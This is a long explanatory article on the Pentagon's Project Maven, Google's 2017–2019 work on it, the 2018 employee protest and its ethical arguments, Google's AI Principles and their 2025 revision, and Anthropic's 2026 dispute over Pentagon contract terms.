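# Project Maven and the 2018 Google employee protest over military AI

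## How Project Maven began and what Google built for it

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense (Pentagon) programme that brings artificial intelligence into military intelligence work. It began on 26 April 2017 with the narrow task of developing software to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Google joined as a subcontractor that September without announcing it, and let the contract expire after its employees protested in 2018. Maven continued without Google and grew into software that the US military now uses to find and prioritise targets.

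Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created the programme. Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed it, and Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran it day to day.

### More video than anyone could watch

The Pentagon had spent tens of billions of dollars on drones and their sensors. A single aircraft could produce many terabytes a day of continuous video, which the military calls full-motion video. When a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, analysts could rewind the footage to see who had planted it and where that person had come from. But Allen (2017), a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, wrote that analysts mostly counted cars and typed the counts into a spreadsheet, and that nobody ever looked at most of what the drones recorded.

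Shanahan's favoured example was a wide-area sensor, a camera system that films several kilometres of ground at once. According to figures he gave Aviation Today (2017), about 20 analysts working 24 hours could exploit only 6 to 12 per cent of its output. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses a smaller case, in which five people stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. (Katrina Manson is a Bloomberg reporter whose 2026 book *Project Maven* draws on hundreds of interviews.) According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017), the last thing Shanahan wanted was "throwing more people at the problem".

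Cukor instead proposed computer vision, software that learns from labelled images to find and classify objects in new ones. Work asked for a demonstration. One of Cukor's colleagues went to San Francisco and paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever one kind of object appeared. That was enough to impress Work, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book (Kraus, 2026).

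Allen says the Pentagon chose to automate the analysis of drone video out of caution. Outside experts had advised the department to pick a narrow problem with plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. But Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. Manson spoke with Cukor every Friday for a year, so her account deserves weight on what he intended. However, Maven later became a targeting system, which gives its founders some reason to remember having planned it that way.

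### The memo of 26 April 2017

Project Maven began with Work's memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The new team's first task was to field technology that would "augment or automate" the handling of video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). This handling included every step from the raw footage to a finding that a commander could use.

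Work gave the team three jobs. The first was to organise the labelling of data and build, buy or adapt algorithms. The second was to determine how much computing power this required and how to get it. The third was to fit the results, in 90-day sprints, into "programs of record", which are Pentagon programmes with their own continuing line in the budget. Ordinary defence purchases take years, and a separate organisation handles each stage.

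The under secretary of defense for intelligence supervised the team, and Shanahan's post made him its director. A steering group drew members from the armed services, the Joint Staff and the Pentagon's general counsel. The team reported directly to Work every month, with the first report due on 1 May, five days after he signed the memo. Allen wrote that the team began with six members, none of them an expert in AI.

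The memo calls for more "actionable intelligence" to support a bombing campaign, though it does not mention weapons or strikes. After its first successes, the team was to bring similar technology to other areas of defence intelligence and absorb the AI projects already under way there. Project Maven took its name from one of those projects. In OTH Journal's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018), Shanahan explained that "Project Maven" already existed in the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which was applying machine learning to overhead imagery, and that the two efforts joined forces.

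### How the software finds a truck

The process starts with a person looking at a still image from a drone, marking each object of interest, and choosing its category from a fixed list. Cukor told a technology conference in the summer of 2017 that Maven's list had 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. The Pentagon has described a few of them (people, vehicles, kinds of building) but not the full list. By December 2017 Maven's labellers had marked more than 150,000 images, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January. It needed that many because a truck looks different at every height, angle and level of blur.

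The next step is to train the model, a neural network, which for this purpose is a very long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers. The model takes in an image and produces guesses about what is where. At first the guesses are useless. The training program compares each guess with the human label, measures the error, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this many times across the whole collection. Nobody writes down a rule for what a truck looks like. Cukor could therefore describe an algorithm as about 75 lines of code inside a larger container, because what the system has learned is stored in the numbers rather than the code. Training requires large numbers of specialised processors, and Maven's team had to build its own computing clusters because nothing the Pentagon owned was suitable.

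Once trained, the network examines new video frame by frame, drawing a box around each likely match and labeling it with a class. The designers choose how confident the network must be before a box appears. A lower threshold produces more false alarms, while a higher one leaves more real people unmarked. Processing each frame separately also caused problems. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson explained that early versions would detect an object in one frame and lose it in the next, so the boxes flickered on and off. Additional software follows an object from frame to frame, and a Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur places it on a map.

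Last, an analyst checks the boxes and corrects the wrong ones, and the corrections help improve the model. Cukor wanted one analyst to do two or three times as much work as before. He said AI would not be "selecting a target" any time soon.

Maven is said to keep a *human in the loop* because an analyst must approve the software's output before anyone acts on it. The phrase specifies who signs off, but very little else. When Work's memo first appeared, Breaking Defense pointed out that whoever prepares the options for a boss often does much of the deciding. An analyst can also reject an incorrect box, but checking boxes won't reveal a person the software missed unless somebody is still watching the whole image.

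### The first weeks in the field

Maven's algorithms reached a combat zone in early December 2017, just over six months after the project received funding. In the official account, analysts working with US Special Operations Command ran the software on video from a ScanEagle, a small drone, somewhere in the Middle East. After a few days it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. The team revised the algorithm six times in about eight days and raised its accuracy to around 80 per cent, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Shanahan blamed the early errors on terrain. The team had trained the network on older footage from the Middle East, and the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and some unfamiliar animals.

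Manson's account is much less flattering. She writes that the team first deployed Maven at Baladogle, a base in Somalia, partly because a failure there would not upset many people. The special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. The team then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work beside them, and they gradually found uses for it. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen. But Kraus, citing the book, reports that more than half of the detections were wrong.

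The scrub and animals Shanahan described would fit Somalia, so both accounts may concern the same deployment, but they would also fit many other places. The accuracy figures are harder to reconcile. "Correct 80 per cent of the time" might mean that 80 per cent of the boxes the software drew were right, or that it found 80 per cent of the objects. Neither account gives the counting method. The higher figure comes from the general in charge after about a week of use, so it seems wise not to rely on it.

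### What Google said it supplied, and what it was building

Cukor had badly wanted Google to work on Maven. He tried DeepMind, the company's best-known AI laboratory, but could not get a reply, and he had no success with Google Brain, another of its research groups. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and was looking for customers, took the work.

Google worked on Project Maven as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia technology company that held the Pentagon contract. The Intercept (2018) gives the contract term as 18 months, from September 2017 to March 2019.

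Google's work on Project Maven became public on 6 March 2018, when Conger and Cameron reported it in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google told them that it was running a pilot to provide "open source TensorFlow APIs" for recognising objects in unclassified data. TensorFlow is Google's library of code for building and training neural networks, and an API is a set of commands that other programs use to work with it. Google added that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only."

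The contract paid for Google's engineering work, not for TensorFlow, which the Pentagon could have downloaded for free. The Intercept (2019) learned from internal emails that in October 2017 Google sent wide-area imagery, with instructions for labelling it, to CrowdFlower, a firm that farms out small tasks to online workers. The workers did not know that the job was for Google or for the military. *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (The Intercept, 2018) describes an internal timeline in which Shanahan visited about 50 members of the Google team that same month. A week later, on 27 October, some of them travelled to Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the Air Force analysts who would use the product and begin testing it in June 2018.

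If Google's first users were to start testing only in June, the software the military deployed to a war zone in December 2017 probably came from other suppliers, of which Maven had several.

The timeline lists Google's initial work as detection, classification and "(limited) tracking" of certain classes of object. This fits the public statement, but the timeline also describes engineers considering "more challenging use-cases" to meet the customer's concerns. Other leaked documents describe a system that would give officials "near-real time analysis" and let them "click on a building and see everything associated with it", including people and vehicles. Quartz's *Google reportedly pitched the US Pentagon a Google Earth-like AI surveillance tool* adds that the pitch covered an entire city. According to Manson, Cukor pictured the product as a Google Earth for war, where a user could click on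 a white dot, take its coordinates and target it.

Google did not deliver that map, and Cukor took the idea elsewhere after the company declined to renew the contract. Google did deliver the detection algorithms, which supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Maven kept using them for a time afterward, with another company maintaining them. Google's statement was therefore roughly accurate about the core function but did not mention where the work was heading. Its weakest phrase was "non-offensive". The software did not fire weapons, but The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) reported that the team's purpose was to help analysts "better target bombing strikes" on ISIS.

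### The money and the silence

Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Aileen Black of the government sales team gave larger figures in the leaked emails of September 2017. She put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She also wrote that as the programme grew, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year".

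The Intercept took the $250 million figure as Google's expected revenue, but Black was describing spending on the programme and did not say how much Google would receive. At the first contract's proportions, Google's share would have been $125 million to $150 million a year. The figure was also a salesperson's forecast about a deal just won. Allen put Maven's cost at about $70 million in December 2017, and the Pentagon added $100 million the following spring, so $250 million was optimistic but not absurd. The $9 million figure is still well below what Google's own sales team had written down for the first 18 months.

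Google stood to gain more from the Pentagon's cloud computing work than from Maven itself. Black called Maven "directly related" to a memo of 13 September about moving the Pentagon to the cloud. The memo did not leak, but The Intercept believes it concerned JEDI, a planned contract worth $10 billion over ten years. This is likely, because the Pentagon had announced JEDI the day before the memo. Black also noted that the Pentagon was "fast tracking" Google's security certification, and called this "priceless". In PBS News Hour's *Amid pressure from employees, Google drops Pentagon’s Project Maven account*, Kate Conger, one of the two reporters who broke the story, described Maven as a foot in the door.

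Google's managers discussed announcing the deal, but nobody ever announced it. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, suggested publicity about ordinary cloud services that would avoid "at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". She feared that a story about Google secretly building AI weapons would be "red meat to the media". Black expected the news to get out eventually and asked whether it would not be better to release it on Google's terms. But Black, worried about freedom-of-information requests, also wrote of the need "to keep Google under the radar". The agreement with ECS barred press releases without mutual consent, and Black told colleagues that the Pentagon would say nothing about Google without the company's approval.

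A reporter at The Intercept (2019) made the request that Black had feared. The Pentagon found 5,000 pages about Google's work and withheld all of them as "critical infrastructure security information", a category for which the law gives explosives, hazardous chemicals and pipelines as examples. The pages might have shown what the 38 classes were and how often the software raised false alarms.

Google's employees learned of the project shortly before the press did, when a description of it reached an internal mailing list in the last days of February 2018. Some were already furious by the time Conger and Cameron published their story.

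## The employees' case against the work, and the replies

A few engineers at Google had known about Maven for months. In late 2017 Laura Nolan, who led a Dublin team responsible for part of Google's cloud infrastructure, heard from a colleague in San Francisco that her team would have to help with a very big upcoming project. She told Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022) that the job was to build "air gapped" data centres, which would let Google process classified information. She asked why the company wanted anything so complex and expensive, and was told it was for Project Maven. Other colleagues told her that it couldn't be happening.

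An air gap is a physical separation between some computers and the rest of a network. Cloud companies normally keep many customers' data on shared machines, whereas a customer with an air gap gets its own hardware. Amazon and Microsoft already ran government clouds of this kind, but Google did not, and it would struggle to win sensitive military contracts without one.

Early in 2018, a group of influential engineers in the cloud division, known to colleagues as the "Group of Nine", refused to build the air gap. Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) bases this account on four current and former employees. One said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, agreed to postpone the feature, and another said only that the engineers got its scope reduced. Google could easily have found other people to write it, so the refusal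 mattered more as an example, and the sources credit it with setting off the larger protest.

### From an internal post to resignations

Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew colleagues' attention to Maven in an internal post, according to workers quoted in an account the AI Now Institute carries. After press reports on 6 March, management tried to settle the matter at the weekly all-hands meeting, where Diane Greene defended the project. One employee said she had left a job at the Pentagon to avoid contributing to military technology, and asked how she could let management know that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, replied that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice.

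Kowitt (2019) reports in *Inside Google's Civil War* that this did not satisfy many people. Google held three town halls on the ethics of AI, with speakers for and against Maven. Protest organisers made sure somebody asked about Maven at every weekly meeting, kept a count of the employees who quit over it, and handed out stickers.

They also wrote a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) made it public on 4 April, when it had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. The count reached about 4,000 in May, and Kowitt puts the eventual total at nearly 5,000. The Tech Workers Coalition tried to spread the protest with a petition asking Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, as well as Google, to refuse Pentagon work, but it had only about 300 signatures when C4ISRNET, a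 military technology publication, checked it.

In May about a dozen employees resigned, in what Gizmodo described as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some thought humans, not algorithms, should do work that might lead to someone's death, and some thought Google should do no military work at all. Several also had other grievances, such as the company's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. A common complaint was that executives had stopped listening. One employee said Google's decisions were not their own, but added, "I do feel responsibility when I see something that I should escalate". Another had realised they could no longer recommend the company to anyone in good faith.

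On 1 June Google said it would not renew the contract.

### The argument of the letter

The letter, which IT-Online (2018) printed in full, is only about 300 words long. Its moral argument comes to this:

1. Whatever Google intends, the military could use Maven's software to help kill people.
2. Google cannot hand the moral responsibility for its technology to a third party.
3. Google's history, its motto ("Don't Be Evil") and its reach into the lives of billions of users set it apart from other contractors.
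4. Therefore Google should cancel Maven, and should adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors will ever build "warfare technology".

The signers added that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire. This business argument could be correct even if Maven were morally acceptable.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises support. If drone surveillance leads to killing and Google shares the blame, that is a reason to cancel Maven, but a permanent ban on warfare technology requires the further premise that military work in general is wrong, or at least wrong for Google. The letter opens with this claim ("Google should not be in the business of war") but offers little argument for it beyond the third premise. The signers also did not define "warfare technology", so it is unclear whether the ban would cover a system for scheduling truck repairs.

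### Whether the software could help to kill

Google publicly answered the first premise with its March statement about human review and "non-offensive uses". In April a spokesperson added that the aim was to save lives and spare people tedious work. Greene assured employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. The signers replied that this ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", since the military, once it had the software, could easily use it to assist with those tasks.

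The signers were right that Maven would help people use weapons, and Robert Work, who had created the programme, more or less agreed. "I fully agree that it might end up with us taking a shot," he said in June 2018, according to Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018). In April, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had concluded from public documents that the system would flag people or objects for a human to look at, and that in some cases a missile strike would follow. General Shanahan was still insisting in late 2019 that Maven was not "a weapons project", according to FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*. Although Maven did not build weapons, his point did not answer the employees' claim.

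In mid-May the academics Lucy Suchman, Lilly Irani (a former Google employee) and Peter Asaro made a more detailed case in *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, an open letter from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). It had at least 260 signatures at first, according to Business Insider, and 1,179 by 25 June. The signers included Noam Chomsky, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Terry Winograd, who had supervised Google co-founder Larry Page's graduate work. Another signer gave his job as senior imagery analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

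The academics tied Maven to "signature strikes", in which the military attacks people because their behaviour, watched from above, fits a suspicious pattern, rather than for anything they are known to have done. They argued that better image analysis would not fix this practice's faults. Their best example was the habit of counting every adult male in a strike zone as a militant, because a military that does this would only make the same mistake faster if its software identified adult males perfectly.

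The academics also predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to weaken or drop human review, and that drones killing on their own authority would then be "just a short step away". The first prediction is plausible, but the second is less convincing for 2018, when Maven's algorithms still had trouble with scrub and unfamiliar animals. Besides asking Google to leave Maven, the academics wanted it to keep users' personal data out of military operations and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. They offered no evidence that Google had given the Pentagon any user data, and Maven worked on drone footage.

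Nolan, who resigned, objected to the surveillance itself, whether or not it led to a missile strike. As she understood the plans, the system would track every individual in an area in close to real time, and its clickable map would show a timeline of each household's dealings with other people. She pointed to a 2012 report on part of Pakistan where people under drone surveillance were afraid to send their children to school or go to funerals. Those drones also fired missiles, so it is hard to tell how much of the fear came from the surveillance alone. Still, having people review each image does not answer Nolan's objection, because that review is part of the surveillance.

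### The lives it might save

Work mainly replied that refusing to help also has victims. Maven might lead to a shot, he said, but it might also save "500 Americans or 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians" from an attack, or prevent an errant strike by US forces. He accused the employees of creating "an enormous moral hazard". Economists use that term when one party takes a risk and another bears the consequences. Work's point seems to have been that engineers in California could avoid taking part in military work while soldiers and civilians elsewhere suffered for their refusal. Captain Sean Heritage, who ran the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, told C4ISRNET that Maven was "focused on minimizing collateral damage".

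An analyst who can review more video is plausibly more likely to notice civilians. But Work's figure of 500 was an illustration, and neither he nor Heritage offered any measurements. Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) reports that two other speakers at the conference where Work spoke questioned using lives saved as a measure. Heather Roff of Cambridge University said that counting lives saved hides a technology's later effects, including its spread to other countries. Christina Monaco, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, asked how many lives you save "if you avoid an action".

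The number of strikes also matters. Suppose better identification halves the civilian deaths in each strike, but faster analysis lets commanders order three times as many strikes. Total civilian deaths then rise by half. Whether Maven would save civilians depended on how the military used the time it gained, and Google had no say in that. In an example from C4ISRNET, the same analysis could help a patrol avoid an ambush or help it attack a camp when it was lightly guarded.

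The argument that the work would save lives could also persuade only some of the objectors. Conger and Cameron noted that a few months before the story broke, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and chair of a Pentagon advisory board, had said the industry worried about the military using its products "to kill people incorrectly". Someone with that worry should welcome a system that really is more accurate, but the argument would not persuade an employee who did not want to help kill even the intended targets.

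Other defenders looked beyond the war against ISIS. Josh Marcuse, who directed the advisory board's staff, said that democracies had to defend themselves against adversaries who would use AI, and that he did not want to arrive at "a smart battlefield with a dumb weapon". He added that the Pentagon needed the industry's help to use AI safely. A researcher who had led a study for the US intelligence community similarly argued in Nature's *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018) that military AI is as inevitable as military electricity was, and that talented researchers will be needed to keep the armed forces within ethical lines.

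This is the best argument for taking part, but it supports taking part on conditions, because a supplier gains influence by being willing to refuse. In April 2018, EFF proposed conditions including an independent ethics board that could veto parts of a project and a commitment by the military not to use the AI for autonomous offensive weapons. It found no public sign of such safeguards in Google's deal. Google was still writing its policy on military AI months after signing the contract, and one of the employees who resigned complained that the company should have dealt with the ethics first.

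Work also accused the protesters of inconsistency. Google had opened an AI centre in Beijing, and he said that the Chinese military would use "anything that's going on in that center". Even if he was right, that would be a reason to close the centre and would have no bearing on whether Maven was acceptable. The protesters were not indifferent to China either. Later in 2018, Google employees including Meredith Whittaker, who had opposed Maven, protested against a censored search engine the company was developing for Chinese users.

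### What a builder answers for

The employees wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." Read literally, this would make the inventor of the spreadsheet responsible for every fraud committed with one. A more careful claim would be that a builder keeps some responsibility, and that the amount depends on what the builder knows and how closely the product fits the harmful use.

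Google has only a loose connection to what people do with TensorFlow, its open-source library. Anyone can download it, including a hospital or a foreign army, and its developers do not know who uses it and cannot take it back. Gizmodo noted that this complicated the employees' demand, because the Pentagon could go on using TensorFlow whether or not Google took its money. People who publish such code may have some duty to consider misuse beforehand, but it would be odd to hold them responsible for a particular air strike.

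An engineer who designs the trigger for a drone's missile knows exactly what the part is for, and it has no other use. Most people would say the engineer shares responsibility for the deaths that follow, justified or not, even though the engineer never picks a target and another person must decide to fire. A later human decision therefore cannot be enough to clear a builder of responsibility. This is a serious problem for Google, since human review was its main defence.

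The work on drone video falls between the two. It resembles designing the trigger in that Google's engineers knew who the customer was and which war it was fighting, and some of them had travelled to an air base to meet the analysts. They were adapting general tools to a military task. But a vehicle detector, unlike a trigger, has many harmless and even protective uses, and several people make decisions between the software marking a vehicle and a missile being fired. It seems fair to conclude that the engineers shared responsibility for the uses they could foresee, including strikes, and for the software's mistakes, while the commander who ordered a strike carried more of it.

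Google's statements mostly addressed the easier cases. "Open source TensorFlow" described the free library, and Greene promised that the technology would not launch weapons. The contract paid for work that fell between supplying free software and launching weapons. When it ended, Google made its own distinction between cloud computing and AI. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, a senior vice president, explained that the firm taking over would use Google's "off-the-shelf" cloud computing for some of the work, but not its AI services.

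The air gap does not fit this scheme. It is a general security feature that banks might also want, and it has less to do with drone strikes than Maven's software did. The nine engineers refused to build it because it would attract the military as a customer, so their objection was broader than one to Maven alone.

The employees' second premise rebuts the excuse that only the customer is to blame, but it doesn't show that the work was wrong. Someone who thinks the campaign against ISIS was just and the strikes careful can accept a share of responsibility for them and build the software with a clear conscience. To justify cancelling the contract, the employees also needed to claim that the killing was unjustified, or that Google had no way to tell whether it was.

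A different defence is that somebody else would have done the work. The employees' letter mentions that Microsoft and Amazon were already taking part, and Google was in fact replaced on Maven. But this defence conflicts with Work's, because Google's refusal could put soldiers in danger only if other companies could not do the job as well. Google probably had substitutes, but not many good ones. Eric Gillespie, whose data company had Work on its advisory board, said that only two of the world's top 100 AI companies did business with the Pentagon. Being replaceable is in any case a weak excuse, since people are responsible for harm they help to cause even if someone else would have helped in their place. Nolan accepted that no individual could stop a large corporation from doing what it wanted, but said she had "the power to walk away and not contribute to it."

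### What made Google different

The third premise is the weakest as an ethical argument. If it is wrong to help with drone strikes, it is wrong for Raytheon too, and Google's motto does not change that. The premise makes better sense as a complaint that Google broke a bargain with its employees, whom it had recruited on the understanding that they would be doing good. Whittaker told Kowitt that the company offered this satisfaction "as part of the perks". Nolan said employees had been pretending to work for a happy company that organised information while Google took "several steps toward killer drones". Executives often answered that Maven supported "our" military, which meant less to a workforce spread around the world.

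Secrecy about the contract strengthened the employees' complaint. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who left in April, cited the lack of clear communication about the contract and how the military was using Google's software. On 8 June Greene admitted in an internal note that the contract was not worth the $9 million she had told staff. She said she had not corrected the figure earlier because the correction would have leaked and started another round of news stories. Shanahan later said that openness was perhaps the biggest lesson he took from the affair, though he considered the project uncontroversial and thought the secrecy had allowed "wild stories" about it to spread.

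### How many engineers agreed

Nature's article gives Google's 2018 headcount as 85,000. On that figure, the 3,100 people who had signed by early April were 3.6 per cent of the workforce, the later 4,000 were 4.7 per cent, and Kowitt's 5,000 would be just under 6 per cent. Breaking Defense used a headcount of 70,000, which makes the 4,000 signers 5.7 per cent. The signers were a small minority by any of these counts, as the company often pointed out.

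The other 95 per cent did not necessarily support Maven. Signing a letter that accuses your employer of joining the business of war carries some risk, and many people never sign anything. Some of those who stayed silent did support the project. Shanahan said that engineers on the Maven team came to feel "a little bit ostracized" by their colleagues. Pichai later said that Google does not run "by referendum" and that he had listened to the people who were actually building AI.

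Surveys give some idea of opinion in the wider industry, though not inside Google in 2018. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET contacted about 4,000 AI professionals at US companies, but only 160 replied. Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38 per cent felt positive about working on AI projects with Pentagon funding, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and fewer than a quarter negative.

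In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read about one imaginary Pentagon contract and said whether they would work on it. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief in the United States, 86 per cent were willing, compared with 42 per cent of those who read about augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. The groups had only 21 and 19 people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is large and fits the other answers. Asked to give the best reason to turn down such work in their own words, 59 per cent mentioned doing harm.

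A larger survey in 2021 by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, drew 1,178 responses from software engineers, a response rate of 1.1 per cent. CSET later compared the two surveys. Most of RAND's respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised. There was also significant concern about AI that recommended lethal force but left the decision to a human, which is much closer to what Google's employees feared Maven would become. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Shanahan directed in 2019, partly funded RAND's survey, according to the data plan for *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*.

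Few people responded to either survey, so either could be quite inaccurate. Both found that most engineers did not object to the Pentagon itself, but that many grew uneasy as the work came closer to killing. If they are right, the signers' demand for a ban on all warfare technology was well outside the mainstream of their profession, though their worry about Maven was much closer to it.

The protesters were only about 5 per cent of the staff, but they worried Google because it depended on hiring scarce engineers. Employees may have less leverage now. A Google researcher told Fortune (2026) that it has become harder for them to exert such pressure as AI-driven automation reduces headcounts across the industry.

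## Google's promise not to build weapons, and how it ended

Google announced on 1 June 2018 that it would not renew its Maven contract but would continue the work until the contract expired in March 2019. Six days later, Sundar Pichai published the AI Principles, Google's rules for what it would and would not do with AI.

### What the principles ruled out

The principles begin with seven objectives, such as that AI should be "socially beneficial". Google then listed four kinds of application for which it would not "design or deploy" AI:

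1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks".
2. Weapons, and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injuring them.
3. Tools for surveillance that breaches "internationally accepted norms".
4. Anything with a purpose contrary to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

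Most of this list was not very concrete, although Pichai called the principles "concrete standards". The rule on overall harm let Google judge for itself whether a technology's benefits outweighed its harms. The rules on surveillance and international law relied on norms that governments dispute and that Google did not specify. That left the rule on weapons as the main limit on what Google could do.

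The weapons rule is narrower than it looks. The word "principal" allows a technology with several uses as long as injuring people is not the main one, and "directly" allows software that contributes to an attack only indirectly. "Implementation" broadens the rule, since it seems to refer to how people actually use a technology. A product designed for something harmless would then be banned if its main use turned out to be hurting people, but Google could apply that part of the test only if it knew how customers were using the product.

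Pichai also said Google would keep working with the military in "many other areas". He named cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and promised to look for more.

The employees' letter had asked for a permanent ban on all warfare technology that also bound Google's contractors. Google's promise covered only AI, did not mention contractors, and came with "a willingness to adapt our approach". A later version, published as Google's *AI Principles*, adds that "this list may evolve". The promise also still allowed work on recruiting and training soldiers, which helps an army fight, so anyone who thought Google should stay out of the business of war had lost that argument. Still, Google had said publicly that it would turn down some military work, whatever the customer paid.

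### Drone video and rented computers

It is unclear whether the weapons rule would have forbidden Maven. Maven passes the test if its help was indirect because an analyst and a commander stood between the software and a bomb. But a rifle scope also needs somebody to pull the trigger, and few people would say that it facilitates injury only indirectly. The word "principal" gives Google a better defence, because the software also had harmless uses and the Pentagon has not published how many detections led to strikes.

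Google kept supplying Maven for nine months after publishing the rule, so it evidently did not think the rule required it to break the contract. Colonel Cukor's planned targeting map would have been much harder to defend under the rule. Under pressure from their staff, Google's executives had already decided to leave Maven when the principles came out.

Google's pledge applied to AI that it designed or deployed, so it did not cover renting out processors, the basic cloud computing that Maven's next contractor was to use from 2019. Kent Walker told employees about the arrangement in an email and said Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the contractor. He did not name the contractor or describe the work it would run on Google's machines, and when The Intercept asked for more details, a spokesperson quoted his email. Neural networks need processors to identify objects such as trucks,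 so Google may still have been helping with the work it had given up.

The principles had some effect. Alex Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), an essay by a research scientist who resigned over the events described below, credits them with Google's 2018 decision to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. Google also lacked the air-gapped cloud that the work would probably have required, so the principles may not have been the only reason.

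### Google removes the list

Google then rebuilt its business with the Pentagon. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI division, Google DeepMind, explained the new principles in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior vice president. According to AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), they pointed to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. They wrote that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security", among other things. When AFP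 asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred it to the post, which did not mention them.

This explanation is weak because the 2018 principles already let Google work with democratic governments and their armed forces. A wish to support them does not explain why Google had to drop its ban on weapons. A better argument would be that authoritarian states will put AI into weapons anyway, and that democracies will be worse off if their best companies refuse to do the same. Defenders of Maven made roughly this argument in 2018. Hassabis and Manyika did not make it, though they may have believed it.

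The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had replaced real commitments with imprecise ones and should put preventing harm ahead of profit. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International also condemned the change. Turner objects that even someone who fully accepts the need to compete with China can specify which uses of AI to supply and which to withhold. He adds that the point of a principle is to commit you in advance, so that large apparent benefits cannot change your mind later.

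As Turner understands it, Google now judges whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. That test was already in the 2018 list, under overall harm. Google kept the test, which depends on the company's own judgement, and dropped the flat prohibition on weapons. According to Turner, Hassabis nevertheless told staff that the principles "haven't changed".

The removal came two weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration, which Pichai attended. The timing doesn't establish a motive, though it looks suspicious. Google didn't need anyone's permission, because the principles were a statement on a website that employees and customers had no right to enforce.

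### The Pentagon's terms and Anthropic's refusal

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which would let the government use a company's AI for anything the law allows. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, already had a Pentagon contract that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's account. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

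The Pentagon argued that it needed the flexibility to make its own national-security decisions, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026). Officials also argued that commercial companies should not dictate how the military uses their products in war or in preparing for it. These arguments have considerable merit. Voters can remove a government, and Congress and the courts can restrain it, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is unelected. A commander might also reasonably worry about software whose maker can object to an operation.

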